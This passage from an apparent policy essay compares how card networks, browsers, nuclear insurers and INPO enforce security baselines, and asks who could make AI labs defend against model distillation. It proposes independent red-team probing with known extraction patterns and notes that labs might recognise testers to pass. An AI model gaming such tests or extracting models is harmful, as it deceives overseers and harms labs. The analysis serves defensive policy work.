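The differences seem to depend more on whether the gatekeeper gains or loses by using the penalty than on how large the penalty can be. Losing card payments would ruin most shops, yet most organisations fall short of the card standard, and a shop's bank loses a client if it is strict. Browser makers get no fees from certificate authorities, and users blame the browser if it lets an impostor through. The utilities own the nuclear insurer, which has to pay when one of them has an accident, so every owner benefits when it is strict with the others.

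How easily outsiders can check compliance matters in a similar way. A payment record shows automatically whether a shop read the chip, and the certificate logs let Google's staff find Symantec's errors in minutes. Nuclear inspectors spend weeks gathering this kind of information about a plant. Grid auditors rely heavily on documents, which is probably one reason utilities put so much work into them.

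The weakest members of these arrangements also lack different things. A shop that has not bought a terminal only needs a reason to buy one, such as liability. A small utility with few security staff may want to comply but not know how, and a fine leaves it with even less money. INPO is the only one of these bodies that spends heavily on such members.

These examples are well known partly because something changed, so they may make efforts to raise baselines look more successful than they usually are. The oil spill commission describes two voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks, and its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to let them manage toxic coal ash themselves, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than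 a billion gallons of it. No regulator backed either scheme the way the NRC backs INPO.

### Candidate gatekeepers for AI labs

Labs are the most promising gatekeepers, but only for the companies that resell their models. Aggregators and cloud platforms need access to the leading models much as shops need card payments. OpenAI already requires some of these intermediaries to get its approval. A lab could go further and copy the chip-card rule by requiring a reseller to pay an agreed sum whenever a distiller gets in through checks weaker than the lab's own.

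In the earlier example of three routes to one model, the route through the reseller cost a distiller 1, against 5 on the lab's own service. A contract that made the reseller pay for lapses would give it a reason to close that gap. The lab could usually tell which reseller was responsible, because the requests arrive under that reseller's credentials. Working out the amount owed is harder. A bank knows how much it lost to a counterfeit card, but nobody knows what a thousand copied answers are worth, so the contract would have to set the amount in advance. It would not cover unauthorised resellers, which have no contract with the lab.

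Most labs need cloud platforms' computers, so Amazon, Google or Microsoft could make strict checks on the labs' defences a condition of supplying them. But like the shops' banks, the platforms earn money from the companies they would have to discipline. Google also competes with the other labs, both it and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A lab that they cut off could complain, as Symantec did, that a rival had judged it, and could point to the antitrust risk of powerful companies acting together. Labs with their own data centres could ignore the condition.

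Insurers could reward good defences with lower premiums. This works in the nuclear industry because an accident would cost the insurer money and the insurer can see INPO's grades. But the main loss from extraction is a smaller lead over competitors, which is hard to value and perhaps impossible to insure. An ordinary insurer would also consider only the losses of the lab it covered, not the harm to other labs. A mutual insurer covering all the labs would consider all their losses, as in the social optimum of Varian's model, but it would first need an insurable loss and a trustworthy grade of each lab's defences.

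Government agencies can take a simpler approach and refuse to buy from labs that do not meet a security baseline, just as American agencies already require cloud services to pass a security assessment. This largely avoids the antitrust problem because the customer sets the terms and competitors do not need to agree on anything. Unlike a bank, the agency does not earn money from the lab it is judging. However, the threat of losing government contracts only influences labs that value them, and the lab with the least to lose from extraction may also sell the least to the government.

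Only a regulator can bind a lab that needs nothing from any of these parties. The nuclear example suggests that regulators and industry bodies work best together, with the law setting a minimum and peers pushing for more. The three largest American labs are planning an unsupervised standards body, which would provide peer pressure but no legal minimum. The oil spill commission also thought that the American Petroleum Institute could not credibly police its members because it lobbied for them. INPO does not lobby for its members. The Frontier Model Forum asks for legal changes, so by this reasoning it would be a poor inspector.

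### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed in a set of slides the reasons other industries would struggle to copy INPO. Utilities had one accident that transformed the industry. They mostly served separate regions and competed little, they used nearly identical technology, and they had no trade secrets to protect from one another. Labs differ on almost every point. Extraction has not yet caused a disaster like Three Mile Island, and a lab may gain customers when a competitor has problems.

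Peer inspectors of a lab's defences would need to understand frontier models, and most people who do work for the lab's competitors. An inspector from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn about its classifiers, customers and perhaps unreleased models. Inspectors from outside the industry would avoid this problem but might lack the expertise. INPO handles a similar shortage by matching the industry's salaries, which would be expensive in AI.

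The small number of leading labs makes coordination easier but expulsion harder to threaten. Three chief executives can meet easily, and groups of two or three did far better than large ones in the experiments on coordination. But expulsion, a gatekeeper's harshest penalty, works only if customers have somewhere else to go. Websites could switch from Symantec to another certificate authority, whereas a government or cloud platform that expelled one of three leading labs would lose a large part of the market. Labs may therefore doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Smaller penalties, such as higher premiums or temporary limits on sales, would be more believable.

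The technology also changes faster than any of the baselines above. A password rule can survive for years after experts abandon it, but OpenAI substantially changed its defences between its September and November model releases. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, while an extraction campaign can be over within a month. Detailed rules for labs would probably be out of date before an auditor arrived. Rules that state a goal would last longer but cause the same arguments over interpretation as in the electricity industry.

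A uniform rule would also require more defence than some labs need. In the earlier model of a distiller that picks the best source, lab C had the weakest model and needed only 1 unit of defence, while lab A needed 5. If a baseline required 5 from everyone, C would add four units without making anyone safer. The grid standards address this by first sorting a utility's systems by importance. A baseline for labs could similarly depend on how good a model is compared with what a distiller can get for free.

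Visibility is the hardest feature to reproduce, because labs have good reasons to keep their classifiers and altered answers secret. A gatekeeper could test how well the defences work instead of reading documents about them. With the labs' consent, an independent team could open accounts through every route a distiller might use, send requests that follow known extraction patterns, and count how many answers it collected before the lab closed each account. The same test would work on careful and careless labs, and it would not expose how their defences work. The labs would have to keep the timing secret from their own staff, and the tests would miss methods the team had not thought of. A lab might also learn to recognise the testers, and could then pass without being good at stopping real distillers.

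Even a strict and accurate baseline would bind only the companies that the gatekeeper has power over. Browser makers could discipline a certificate authority in any country, because the browser on the user's own computer does the checking. No similar check can stop a distiller from using a foreign lab that sells access cheaply, or an open-weight model already on the distiller's own computers. American government buyers and regulators have little hold over developers in China, and unauthorised resellers can move to wherever the rules are loosest. A baseline for American labs could therefore protect only the abilities that distillers can't find elsewhere. At the moment, American labs have a lead of only a few months, so a gatekeeper that took two years to act, as Google did with Symantec, would be protecting abilities that anyone could already download.
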